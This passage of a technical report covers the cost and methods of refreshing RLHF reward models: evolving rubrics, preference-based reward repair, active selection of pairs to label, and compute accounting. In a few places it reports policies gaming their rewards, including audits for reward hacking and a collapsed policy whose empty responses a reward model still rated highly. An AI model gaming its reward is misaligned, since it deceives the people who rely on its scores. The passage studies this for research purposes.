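| EvoRS's final program, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS without comparing candidates | 57.0 | 62.5 |
| EvoRS without the option to reject changes | 56.8 | 63.9 |
| EvoRS without memory of past revisions | 56.9 | 62.4 |

In writing, EvoRS had a small advantage over the fixed rubric, scoring higher on 502 of 994 prompts and lower on 463. In role-play, it won 145 of 194 comparisons with the fixed rubric and was the only method that improved on the starting policy.

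The most useful ablation trained the policy with EvoRS's final program from the first step onward. The policy ended up slightly worse at role-play than it started, so the whole gain disappeared. Scoring rules that were simply better should have worked at least as well from the beginning, so the rules apparently have to suit the current policy. That means a developer can't pay for one such run and reuse its final reward in the next.

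With EvoRS, a training step took 801 seconds on average, 57% longer than the 511 seconds with the fixed task rubric. The agent accounted for only about 49 of the extra seconds. Most of the rest presumably went into running a more complicated reward on every response. The GPT-5.4 calls also cost money, which these times don't reflect.

### Repairing a reward with a few hundred preferences

In Dynalize, λ is the same for every penalty, whether readers hate the habit or hardly notice it. A small number of human labels could set λ properly for each penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to handwritten reward functions. It keeps the original function and adds a correction learned from preferences. The premise is that a flawed reward may be wrong in only a few situations, so correcting it should take fewer preferences than learning a new one from scratch.

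The saving is easy to see for a single penalty. Take pairs of stories with equal scores from the reward model, where only one story has the habit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should choose the other story with probability σ(λ). The standard error of the estimate of λ from n labels is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}, \qquad p = \sigma(\lambda)$$

For λ = 0.5, p is 0.62, and 200 labels estimate λ with a standard error of about 0.15. At $2.50 per label, each penalty costs $500. Twenty penalties would cost $10,000, close to the $11,000 for a 4,400-label refresh, so labeling for individual penalties makes sense only for the habits that affect the most responses.

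The estimate would be wrong if stories with the habit also differed in some other way that readers care about. Random mistakes by annotators would make λ too small. Judging stories in pairs would still miss a habit like "galactic", which bothers readers only when they see it repeatedly. For such a habit, each rater would have to compare two sets of stories, perhaps ten from each policy.

### Errors that the policy and its evaluators share

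Reweighting old labels can't distinguish between two reward functions that give the same score differences on every labeled pair, because the two have the same loss under any weights. For example, if people labeled only stories with plots, reweighting can't favor "more detail is better until the plot disappears" over "more detail is always better", however often the developer retrains.

Penalties and evolving rubrics add new judgments, but these come from language models. Suppose the model that proposes penalties is also biased toward rich detail. Its penalties would still remove many other habits, such as stock openings and repeated words. The reward would change every few steps and the judges' scores would rise, but the stories would keep losing their plots. Frequent revision could even hide the problem by making the reward seem up to date. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its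 evaluator can come to share blind spots, and that risk is especially relevant here.

Ackermann and colleagues used a baseline that nearly tests the extreme case, in which the policy's own responses supply the labels. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and the reward model is retrained to prefer a response with the most common meaning over one with a different meaning. If most responses have drifted the same way, this rewards the drift. On summaries, the method won 57.1% of comparisons, while standard training without retraining the reward model won 62.9%, though the method's results varied widely between runs. In chat, one policy did slightly better with this method than with standard training, and the other did worse.

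None of the three main studies had people compare the quality of the final policies.

| Study | What it spends instead of labels | Who judged quality | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | 19% more training time, stored probabilities | A gold reward model, GPT-4.1 nano | None |
| Baldo and colleagues | A check of every response, a large model every five steps | Language models | None |
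| Li and colleagues (EvoRS) | 57% more training time, an agent every five steps | Three language models | 60 responses, for reward hacking only |

In the counseling experiment, GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and gave the benchmark scores in the table above, so the policy's scores could have risen partly because it learned to match GLM 5.2's biases. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the final scores were 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them, a larger gap than with GLM 5.2. A bias specific to GLM 5.2 is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but a bias shared by many language models still could.

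In the narrower human check of EvoRS, people labeled 60 role-play responses for reward hacking without knowing which method had produced them. Two of the automatic auditors agreed with the majority label 90% and 88% of the time. The auditors could count only the kinds of hacking that the team had defined from the starting policy's outputs. Fixing this list in advance kept the comparison fair, but the results would miss any new kind of shortcut learned during training.

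Before relying on a corrected reward, a developer can fill this gap by having people compare outputs from the resulting policy with outputs from one trained on the uncorrected reward. At $2.50 each, 400 comparisons cost $1,000 and give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Some raters should read whole sets of stories, and the instructions should ask about plot as well as style. If the language-model judges report a clear improvement and the raters don't, the developer should stop revising the reward and buy a batch of new labels.

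## Choosing which outputs to label

At the illustrative prices above, a policy can generate a 1,000-token story for about a cent, while a person's comparison of two stories costs $2.50 or more. A developer can therefore generate many more pairs than it can afford to label, and use active selection to buy labels only for the pairs likely to improve the reward model most. Active selection did very well in one large simulation, where it was part of a larger set of changes, but in several other experiments randomly chosen pairs did just as well as actively selected ones.

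### Ways to rank candidate pairs

Suppose the current policy writes 16 stories for one prompt. They form 120 pairs, and the budget covers one label.

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the pair for which the reward model's predicted probability p is closest to one half. It needs only the 16 scores from the existing reward model. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) ranked 100 simulated items using a version of this rule that favors pairs with a high p(1 − p). Random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat the ranking this version produced with fewer than 2,500. But each item was compared dozens of times. In a refresh, people usually compare each story once, and the reward model has to generalize to stories that nobody compared.

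A probability may be near one half because the reward model lacks data on stories like these, or because the two stories are equally good. In the second case, the label is close to random and the reward model learns little from it.

Optimal design, a method from statistics, looks at how well the existing labels cover each kind of pair. It describes a pair by z, the difference between the two responses' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent them. After t labels, the matrix

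$$A = \sum_{s=1}^{t} p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^{\top}$$

measures what the labels have covered, and the error bar on a new pair's predicted score difference is proportional to √(zᵀA⁻¹z). G-optimal design tries to shrink the largest error bar. D-optimal design chooses the pair that most increases the determinant of A, which shrinks the uncertainty over all directions together. Both rules produce a diverse set of labels, because repeating a familiar kind of pair adds little to A. They need one pass of a model over each response and some matrix arithmetic.

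Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a wide error bar doesn't matter if all of it lies on one side of zero, since the reward model then already knows which response people prefer. Their rule selects the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |\hat{r}(z)|$$

where r̂ is the estimated score difference and D is the half-width of its error bar. An estimate of 3 ± 2 gives −1, and an estimate of 0.2 ± 0.5 gives 0.3. The rule selects the second pair, although its error bar is narrower.

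The remaining rules estimate how much information a label would provide, and they need several reward models that all fit the existing labels. The variance rule selects the pair on which the models' predicted probabilities vary most. A closely related rule calculates the expected information gain,

$$h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h(p_i), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p_i is the prediction of model i and p̄ is the average over M models. The table applies the rules to three invented pairs, with four reward models.

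| Pair | Four predictions | Average p | p(1 − p) | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical stories | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A richly detailed story and a plainer one with a better plot | 0.90, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.40 bits |
| A good story and an incoherent one | 0.95, 0.97, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.003 bits |

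Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish the pair of nearly identical stories from the pair in which one story has better detail and the other has a better plot. The variance rule selects the second pair, because its label would show which of the four reward models are wrong.

The variance rule can't find the mistakes that reward models trained on the same labels tend to share. If all four gave the detailed story a 90% chance, the variance would be zero and nobody would label the pair. Random selection would include such pairs in proportion to how often the policy produces them. A developer who uses active selection should still choose some pairs at random.

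### Four training methods compared at DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues ran the most ambitious test of active selection for a language model. Their policy and reward models all started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects such as writing, coding, math and summarization, another 1,000 for tuning, and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

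A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human raters. Google had trained this reward model on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and chose a response at random with that probability. The same simulator measured the results by estimating how often a rater would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

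The experiment compared the three schedules described at the start with a fourth method, information-directed exploration, which adds active selection to online training.

| Method | Policy that writes the responses | Pair sent to the rater | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses | Reward model once, then policy once |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous block | Two random responses | Both from scratch every 25,600 labels |
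| Online | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | Both slightly after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The two out of 16 with the highest variance | As online, plus an ensemble |

Asghari and colleagues estimated the variance by adding an ensemble of 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model. The large network processes each response once, and every head turns the resulting embedding into its own score. Each head is the sum of two parts, one with fixed random parameters and one that trains on the labels. The fixed parts help make the scores vary across heads for responses unlike those that raters have compared, and training reduces this variation where there are labels. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters, so it takes much less compute than 100 separate reward models.

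With this ensemble, the variance rule tends to select responses that differ in substance. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The small constant that keeps both online methods from collapsing is what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. The policy trains on each pair in both orders, and the reinforcement signal for a response is

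$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where p is the predicted probability that a rater will prefer it and ε is the nudge. If p is 0.8 for one response and ε is zero, the signals are +0.3 for that response and −0.3 for the other. Training then pushes one response down as hard as it pushes the other up. With ε = 0.05, an invented value, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25, so on balance training makes the sampled responses more probable. A lower learning rate also delayed the collapse but gave worse results. The nudge may work by preventing probability from shifting toward text that the policy never sampled, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

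Information-directed exploration produced the tenfold saving mentioned earlier, using fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. It did so before the periodic method had finished its first block, when that method was still identical to offline training. The experiment therefore can't show whether frequent updates beat a periodic schedule with smaller blocks at 20,000 labels.

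The saving in labels didn't require many more responses. For every 64 labels, the online methods generate 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. That is 32 responses per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline training generates two responses per label for the rater and about two more for policy training, or about 800,000 for 200,000 labels. But Asghari and colleagues developed each method by trial and error, which requires no human labels in simulation. With real raters, many of those trials would have needed new labels.

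### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. They fitted each method's win rate with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve reaches a 50% win rate, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Let the subscript 0 stand for offline training and 1 for information-directed exploration. Setting the two win rates equal gives

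$$n_0 = a_0\left(\frac{n_1}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_0}, \qquad \frac{n_0}{n_1} \;\propto\; n_1^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}$$

The gain n₀/n₁ therefore grows with the number of labels whenever b₁ is larger than b₀, and the ratio b₁/b₀ determines how fast. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at 1 million implies a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 2.0, the projected gain at 1 million labels would be 500, and with 1.8 it would be about 230. A small error in either fitted exponent can change the projection severalfold.

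The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels that the prompts allowed. The formula assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. But Ackermann and colleagues argue that labels on the starting policy's responses can leave an error that no further labels remove. Offline training might then level off below the target, and even a billion labels would not reach it. If information-directed exploration leveled off first, the gain would be smaller than projected. A budget should therefore rely on the measured gain of about tenfold.

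Only part of the measured gain comes from selection, because information-directed exploration differs from offline training both in when it updates the models and in which pairs it labels. The online method is the proper baseline for selection, since it also generates 16 responses per prompt and updates after every batch. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and selection each gave a large gain, but they state a factor only for the two together. If online training alone cut the number of labels to a quarter, selection would contribute the remaining factor of 2.5. They put the gains from active exploration in earlier work, which used much narrower sets of prompts, at two to five times.

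### Random pairs as a strong baseline

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the training method the same and changed only how they chose pairs. They used online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and other models supplied the labels.

Their active method first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy gave its own responses low probability on average. It then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is a multiple of

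$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and so measures how much more probable response y has become since the start of training. The table shows how often the trained policy beat its starting point in the harmlessness tests, with random pairs first and selected pairs second. Each figure is an average of three runs, according to the judge that also supplied the training labels.

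| Judge | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | 73.7%, 96.5% | 97.9%, 96.7% | 78.9%, 97.4% |
| Beaver (safety reward model) | 86.3%, 87.5% | 60.2%, 60.5% | 54.9%, 75.9% |
| Skywork (strong reward model) | 77.1%, 72.7% | 60.9%, 61.5% | 73.6%, 72.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.5%, 78.5% | 85.1%, 66.4% | 68.5%, 65.1% |

Each method won six of the twelve comparisons. Random pairs won five of the six comparisons that used the two stronger judges, Skywork and GPT-5 mini. Random pairs also remained competitive when Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on general instructions with three sizes of GPT-5.

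Active selection had its three largest advantages where training on random pairs sometimes ruined the policy. In those cases, average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points with random pairs and by less than one point, if at all, with selected pairs. The random runs varied so much that one collapsed run out of three could explain each average. In one collapsed run, the Gemma policy ended up giving only empty responses, but Beaver still rated them above the starting policy's responses more than 70% of the time.

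Selection thus seems to protect against some of the damage done by a poor judge, contrary to the conclusion in the study's abstract. But a better judge gave the same protection. With Skywork or GPT-5 mini as the judge, none of the three policies lost benchmark accuracy on average when trained on random pairs. A developer who sees such collapses should probably improve the reward model before adding active selection.

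Active selection also slowed training. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time went into generating a pool of candidates and calculating the entropies and reward differences.

### Tests on human labels

In all the language-model experiments described so far, other models supplied the labels. Zhao and Jun instead tested their rule on Anthropic's public data set, in which crowdworkers had chosen between responses. The pairs already had labels, but each selection method was given only the labels of the pairs it selected, in batches of 50. The reward model was a single layer on top of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model whose parameters stayed fixed.

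Averaged over 50 runs, selecting with the rule that combines the error bar and the estimated score difference led to more accurate predictions of held-out human choices than random selection. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used each reward model to pick the best of eight new responses. Two larger reward models tended to score the picks higher when the combined rule had chosen what to label, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

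Zhou and Biyik (2026) got a less favorable result in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They trained small reward models for simulated robots and mazes, with 60 chosen comparisons per task. Their method tracks which settings of the reward model's parameters remain plausible, but only within a 200-dimensional space, which makes the calculation fast. They compared it with four other ways of representing uncertainty, including an ensemble.

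With simulated labels, information gain clearly improved on random selection for three of the five methods. The subspace method's improvement was too small to rule out chance. When Zhou and Biyik used real crowd labels, no active method beat its random counterpart, and none of the reward models fitted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the cause was probably differing preferences among annotators, since each model represents a single set of preferences.

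These two studies don't settle whether selection helps when the labels come from people. The study of Anthropic's data is closer to a real refresh because it uses language, but its selections come from a fixed pool of old pairs. Neither study collected human labels on the outputs of a changing policy or trained all the parameters of a large reward model.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold gain against offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared selected pairs with random pairs from the current policy. Both results are consistent with random pairs from the current policy being much better than pairs from the starting policy. A developer who still collects every label at the start will probably gain more from regular refreshes than from any selection rule.

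The selection rules are also nearly opposite in one respect. In the table of three story pairs, the variance rule selects the pair on which the reward models disagree. A rule based on the largest score difference would select the pair with a good story and an incoherent one, which has the clearest winner. Labeling such a pair can be worthwhile if the model's prediction is confident but wrong, but usually the label only confirms it. Oh and colleagues also sum entropy over all the words in a response, which may favor prompts with long answers over prompts on which the policy is unsure. They tested only this active method, so their results don't rule out a benefit from the variance rule.

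The lack of a separate reward model may also matter, because DPO gives each response a single implicit reward with no measure of its uncertainty. An ensemble could be added to DPO, but adding one to an existing reward model is easier. Asghari and colleagues found that online training without a reward model performed much worse than their own method.

Differences between human annotators and the simulator probably explain some of the rest. The DeepMind simulator makes random choices on close pairs, but all its choices come from one scoring function and follow the same formula that the reward model assumes. People differ in their tastes, and a pair that divides the ensemble may also divide the annotators. Suppose annotators are right on 75% of random pairs but only 65% of selected ones. By the formula above for annotators, a label on a selected pair then has 36% of the value it would have at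 75% accuracy, so selected pairs would have to be 2.8 times as informative to make up for the extra noise.

### What theory proves about random selection

Theoretical results show that random selection can waste many labels in particular cases. Zhao and Jun consider d independent kinds of pair, all with clear winners except one, whose score difference is a small number ε. Spreading labels evenly across the kinds, as random selection does on average, takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε² to learn every winner. Their rule stops labeling each kind once its winner is clear, and needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these figures are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove a minimum number of labels that any method needs, including random selection.

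But a poor rule for exploring can waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyzes methods that favor responses whose quality is uncertain but might be high. In an example with three possible responses, one such method keeps comparing the two bad ones, which never shows how either differs from the good one. The method can continue this way for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Li and Yan propose instead comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous version. This requires no ensemble, so it takes little extra compute to try.

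Their guarantee applies to a fixed list of possible responses, and its bound grows with the square of the list's length. It therefore can't give a label count for stories, because the number of possible stories is practically infinite. Neither paper establishes how many random on-policy labels a large language model needs. Theory can therefore suggest which rules to test, but not how much they will save.

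### When selection pays for itself

Selection pays if the number of labels saved, times the price of a label, exceeds the cost of the selection. Let N be the number of random labels needed, c the price of a label, s the cost of selection per label bought, and g the number of random labels that one selected label replaces. The developer then buys N/g labels instead of N, and selection pays if

$$N\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)c \;>\; \frac{N}{g}\,s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (g-1)\,c > s$$

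Selected pairs may take people longer to judge. If their labels cost c′ instead of c, the condition becomes

$$g > \frac{c' + s}{c}$$

Suppose the developer generates 16 stories per prompt instead of two. The 14 additional stories cost about 14 cents, and running a reward model on all 16 costs about 3 cents at $2 per million tokens, so s is $0.17. The table gives the break-even value of g and the share of labels that selection has to save.

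| Labeler | Price on random pairs | Price on selected pairs | Break-even g | Labels to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.03 | $0.03 | 6.7 | 85% |
| General annotator | $2.50 | $2.50 | 1.07 | 6% |
| General annotator, 25% slower on selected pairs | $2.50 | $3.13 | 1.32 | 24% |
| Expert | $75 | $75 | 1.002 | 0.2% |
| Expert, 25% slower on selected pairs | $75 | $93.75 | 1.25 | 20% |

With AI labels, it is almost always better to label more random pairs. With human labels, the computing cost of choosing pairs hardly matters. Even the twentyfold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured adds only 172 seconds per cycle, or about 19 cents at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. Their finding is still a good reason for caution, because even that small expense is wasted if the method saves no labels. A developer whose training already generates and scores 16 responses per prompt can add a small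 ensemble for much less than $0.17 per label.

For a refresh with 4,400 general labels, a g of 1.5 would save about $3,200 after the cost of selection, or $1,300 if selected pairs took 25% longer to judge. Building and maintaining the selection system could easily cost more than it saves, so a developer with a small program and inexpensive labels should probably choose pairs at random.

A pilot can measure g before the developer commits to a method. For example, people label 1,000 selected pairs and 1,500 random ones, and the developer trains one reward model on the selected pairs and others on 500, 1,000 and 1,500 of the random ones. If the selected pairs give the same accuracy as 1,300 random ones, g is 1.3. The test pairs have to be a separate random sample, because selected pairs are unusually hard and don't represent what the policy normally writes. As with the choice between human and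 AI labels, the developer should also train a small policy on each reward model. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, too, reward models of clearly different accuracy led to almost equally good policies.

The pilot is most worthwhile for expert labels. On the $330,000 refresh, a g of 1.3 would save about $76,000 if experts judged selected pairs as quickly as random ones, but only about $12,000 if selected pairs took them 25% longer. The pilot should therefore record how long each comparison takes as well as how much the reward model learns from it.

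## The compute cost of retraining and running reward models

Choosing pairs takes little compute compared with retraining the reward model, scoring rollouts with it and training the policy again. Of those last three steps, retraining the reward model usually takes the least. The total depends mostly on whether each refresh leads to a new policy run, and on whether the reward comes from a model that outputs a single number or from a judge that writes out its reasoning.

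### Counting operations

Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. When a language model reads a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many FLOP, for a total of about 6 per parameter per token. This common approximation ignores the work of relating each token to all earlier ones, which matters in very long texts. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so only those count.

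Let N_P and N_R be the numbers of parameters in the policy and the reward model, L the tokens per response, n the number of labeled pairs and M the number of rollouts. Each label covers two responses, so retraining the reward model with one pass through the labels costs

$$C_{\text{retrain}} = 6N_R \cdot 2L \cdot n = 12\,N_R L n$$

In a policy run, the policy generates each rollout, the reference policy reads it for the KL penalty, the reward model scores it, and the policy trains on it:

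$$C_{\text{run}} = (2 + 2 + 6)\,N_P L M + 2\,N_R L M$$

The table applies these formulas to two models with 8 billion parameters each, 1,000-token stories, 4,400 labels and 100,000 rollouts.

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Retraining the reward model | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Generating the rollouts | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Reading them with the reference policy | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Scoring them | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Updating the policy | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
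| Whole policy run | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |

When the two models are the same size, training the reward model on one pair takes as much compute as training the policy on one rollout. Retraining here therefore takes 4.4% as much compute as the policy run. Developers often make several passes through the labels, and the five that Wolf and colleagues made would raise the figure to 22%. Some algorithms also train a value function, which would add two thirds to the run's compute if it were as large as the policy.

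### How costs grow with the number of refreshes

If every refresh adds n labels and the developer retrains from scratch on all labels so far, the number of pairs to process over K refreshes is

$$n\,(1 + 2 + \dots + K) = n\,\frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

If each of K refreshes adds a batch of n labels, updating the existing reward model on only the new labels would process Kn labels in total. Over eight refreshes, that is 8 batches, compared with 36 for retraining on all accumulated labels each time. Over sixteen refreshes, it is 16 batches compared with 136.

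The compute needed for policy training also depends on whether the developer resumes or restarts the policy after each refresh. Resuming can spread 100,000 rollouts over all eight rounds, while restarting takes up to 100,000 for each round. The table gives total FLOP over eight refreshes for the same example.

| | Resume the policy | Restart the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Update the reward model on new labels only | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ |
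| Retrain it on all labels | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Restarting the policy adds almost six times as much compute as retraining the reward model on all labels. But if the developer begins with a large pool of labels, each retraining must process that pool again. With the 86,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected before its first update, eight retrainings would process about 846,000 comparisons in total and use slightly more FLOP than eight full policy runs.

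Restarting was the most robust choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but resuming uses much less policy compute. A developer who resumes could discard the whole eight-refresh run and begin again six times, and still use less than by restarting at every refresh. Saved checkpoints further reduce the risk of resuming. If the human win rate falls after the fifth refresh, the developer can return to the policy from the fourth and lose only 12,500 rollouts.

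The case for restarting depends on undetected damage. A policy may lose a little plot or variety in each round, too little for a few hundred comparisons to reveal, and resuming carries every loss forward. A reasonable compromise is to resume by default, restart whenever a test fails, and schedule one or two restarts even if every test passes, to compare with the resumed policy. Nobody has tested this schedule on a large model with human labels.

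### One-pass reward modeling

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, replace full retraining with an update that uses each new label once and then discards it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features,

$$r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top \theta$$

where φ is the list of numbers that a language model computes just before its output layer and θ holds the weights to learn. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features, and let c be 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss for the new label is

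$$g_t = \big(\sigma(z^\top\theta_t) - c\big)\,z$$

A matrix H_t summarizes what earlier labels covered, much like the matrix A in optimal design. The update has four steps, with η as the step size:

1. Add the new pair's contribution to the matrix: $\tilde H_t = H_t + \eta\,\sigma'(z^\top\theta_t)\,zz^\top$.
2. Move the weights: $\theta' = \theta_t - \eta\,\tilde H_t^{-1} g_t$.
3. If θ′ lies outside the allowed range, replace it with the nearest permitted θ_{t+1}, measuring distance with the same matrix.
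4. Store $H_{t+1} = H_t + \sigma'(z^\top\theta_{t+1})\,zz^\top$ for the next round.

Dividing by the matrix makes the update smaller for features that the old labels covered well. Suppose the reward model has two features, detail and plot, with H = 100 for detail, which the old labels covered well, and H = 1 for plot, which they barely covered. A rater chooses a story that is one unit higher on both features, a choice the reward model had given a 50% chance. With η = 1, the weight on plot rises by 0.40 and the weight on detail by only 0.004.

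The matrix stays the same size as labels accumulate, so the time and storage per round stay constant. Refitting at round t requires calculating gradients for all t labels about log t times, so the computation per round grows as t log t.

Li and colleagues also prove that accuracy improves at a known rate. If the method selects the pairs with the widest error bars, the gap in true reward between the resulting policy and the best possible one is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

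$$d\,\sqrt{\kappa / T}$$

where T is the number of labels, d the number of features, and κ the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible score differences. κ is at least 4 and reaches about 150 if scores can differ by 5. Quadrupling the labels halves the bound. But with 4,096 features, κ = 150 and 30,000 labels, the expression equals about 290, far more than any difference in reward in this example. The guarantee describes how errors shrink and can't tell a developer how many labels to buy.

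Li and colleagues used features from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained on 6,400 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. Each row is an average of five runs.

| Choice of pairs | Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Full refitting | 69.5% | 4,876 s |
| Random | One pass | 69.0% | 1,456 s |
| Selected | Full refitting | 69.8% | 4,982 s |
| Selected | One pass | 70.4% | 1,489 s |

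The one-pass method was more than three times as fast, with differences in accuracy barely larger than the variation between runs. The responses came from a fixed data set, so the comparison doesn't test whether the method keeps up with a changing policy.

A developer may be able to get most of the saving without the new method. If the features never change, the developer can compute them once and store them. The features for the 35,200 pairs from eight refreshes take up less than 300 megabytes, and 100 passes over them would require less compute than scoring a single story. The important decision is whether to freeze the network that produces the features, because a frozen network may have no feature that separates a story with a weak plot from one with no plot. In that case, changing the weights on its features cannot repair the reward. The developer could retrain the whole network at the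 fourth and eighth refreshes and update only the last layer at the others. Full retraining would then process 12 batches instead of 36.

### Where the time goes

Generating rollouts accounts for only a sixth of the FLOP in the example run, but it usually takes the most time, as these figures from systems papers show.

| Source | Training run | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec* | RLHF | more than 68% |
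| *History Rhymes* (2025) | Code, responses up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Math, responses up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Responses up to 32,000 tokens or more | more than 95% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) | Reasoning, 8 billion parameters | 81% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Reasoning, 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 87% |

The policy generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to load the model's parameters from memory for each one. A reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response together. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports GPU utilization below 40% during generation. Long responses make this worse because the batch isn't finished until the longest response is. In a chat data set that Wang and colleagues examined, the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. In their tests, a group of GPUs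 generating 24 responses at once produced 1,453 tokens per second, while a group with one response left produced 103.

Generation takes a smaller share of the time when responses are short. In an earlier stage of the *CantoneseLLM v2* project, generation took 37% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23% for the larger one, whose policy updates took 41%. These runs scored answers with fixed rules, and scoring took about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps.

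*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks down the time taken by a training step with a learned reward model, for a 70-billion-parameter policy on 64 GPUs writing 128 responses of 512 tokens. Generating the responses takes 30 to 45 seconds, scoring them takes 5 to 8 seconds, running the reference policy on them takes 4 to 6 seconds, and updating takes 8 to 12 seconds. Scoring with an ordinary reward model therefore takes about a tenth of the step. The guide doesn't make clear whether these times are measurements or estimates.

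These shares make restarting the policy even less attractive. If generation takes 70% of a run's time, and retraining the reward model uses the GPUs as efficiently as the rest of the run, then retraining on 4,400 pairs takes 1.6% as long as the run, rather than the 4.4% estimated from FLOP alone. Even with Anthropic's large initial pool, eight retrainings would take less than 40% as long as eight policy runs.

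FLOP counts are also a poor basis for estimating total GPU time. As a baseline, Yan and colleagues used a standard system to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on eight H200 GPUs for about 70 hours, or 560 GPU-hours. The run processed about 600 batches of 112 responses. If the responses averaged 1,000 tokens, the formulas above give 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H200 could perform in under two hours at its peak rate. Longer responses or repeated updates would raise the count severalfold, but they can't plausibly explain the 300-fold gap between this estimate and the actual GPU time. A developer should use FLOP counts to compare options, but set the budget by timing a few dozen real training steps.

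### Scalar models, ensembles and judges

The choice of reward affects the compute cost of every rollout. The table compares several types of reward, all built on an 8-billion-parameter model. The judges read 500 tokens of instructions and write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The memory figures cover only the parameters, at two bytes each.

| Reward for one 1,000-token story | Tokens written | FLOP, relative to one scalar model | Memory |
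|---|---|---|---|
| One scalar reward model | 0 | 1 | 16 GB |
| Four separate reward models | 0 | 4 | 64 GB |
| 100 small heads on one model | 0 | less than 1.05 | less than 17 GB |
| Judge scoring the story alone | 1,000 | 2.5 | 16 GB |
| Judge comparing it with a reference story | 1,000 | 3.5 | 16 GB |
| The same judge, in both orders | 2,000 | 7 | 16 GB |

An ensemble of separate models multiplies compute and memory use. Small heads like those Asghari and colleagues used for selection avoid this, but they all receive the same features. If the network represents two kinds of stories almost identically, the heads will probably agree about them even when the labels are missing. Separate networks are somewhat more likely to disagree.

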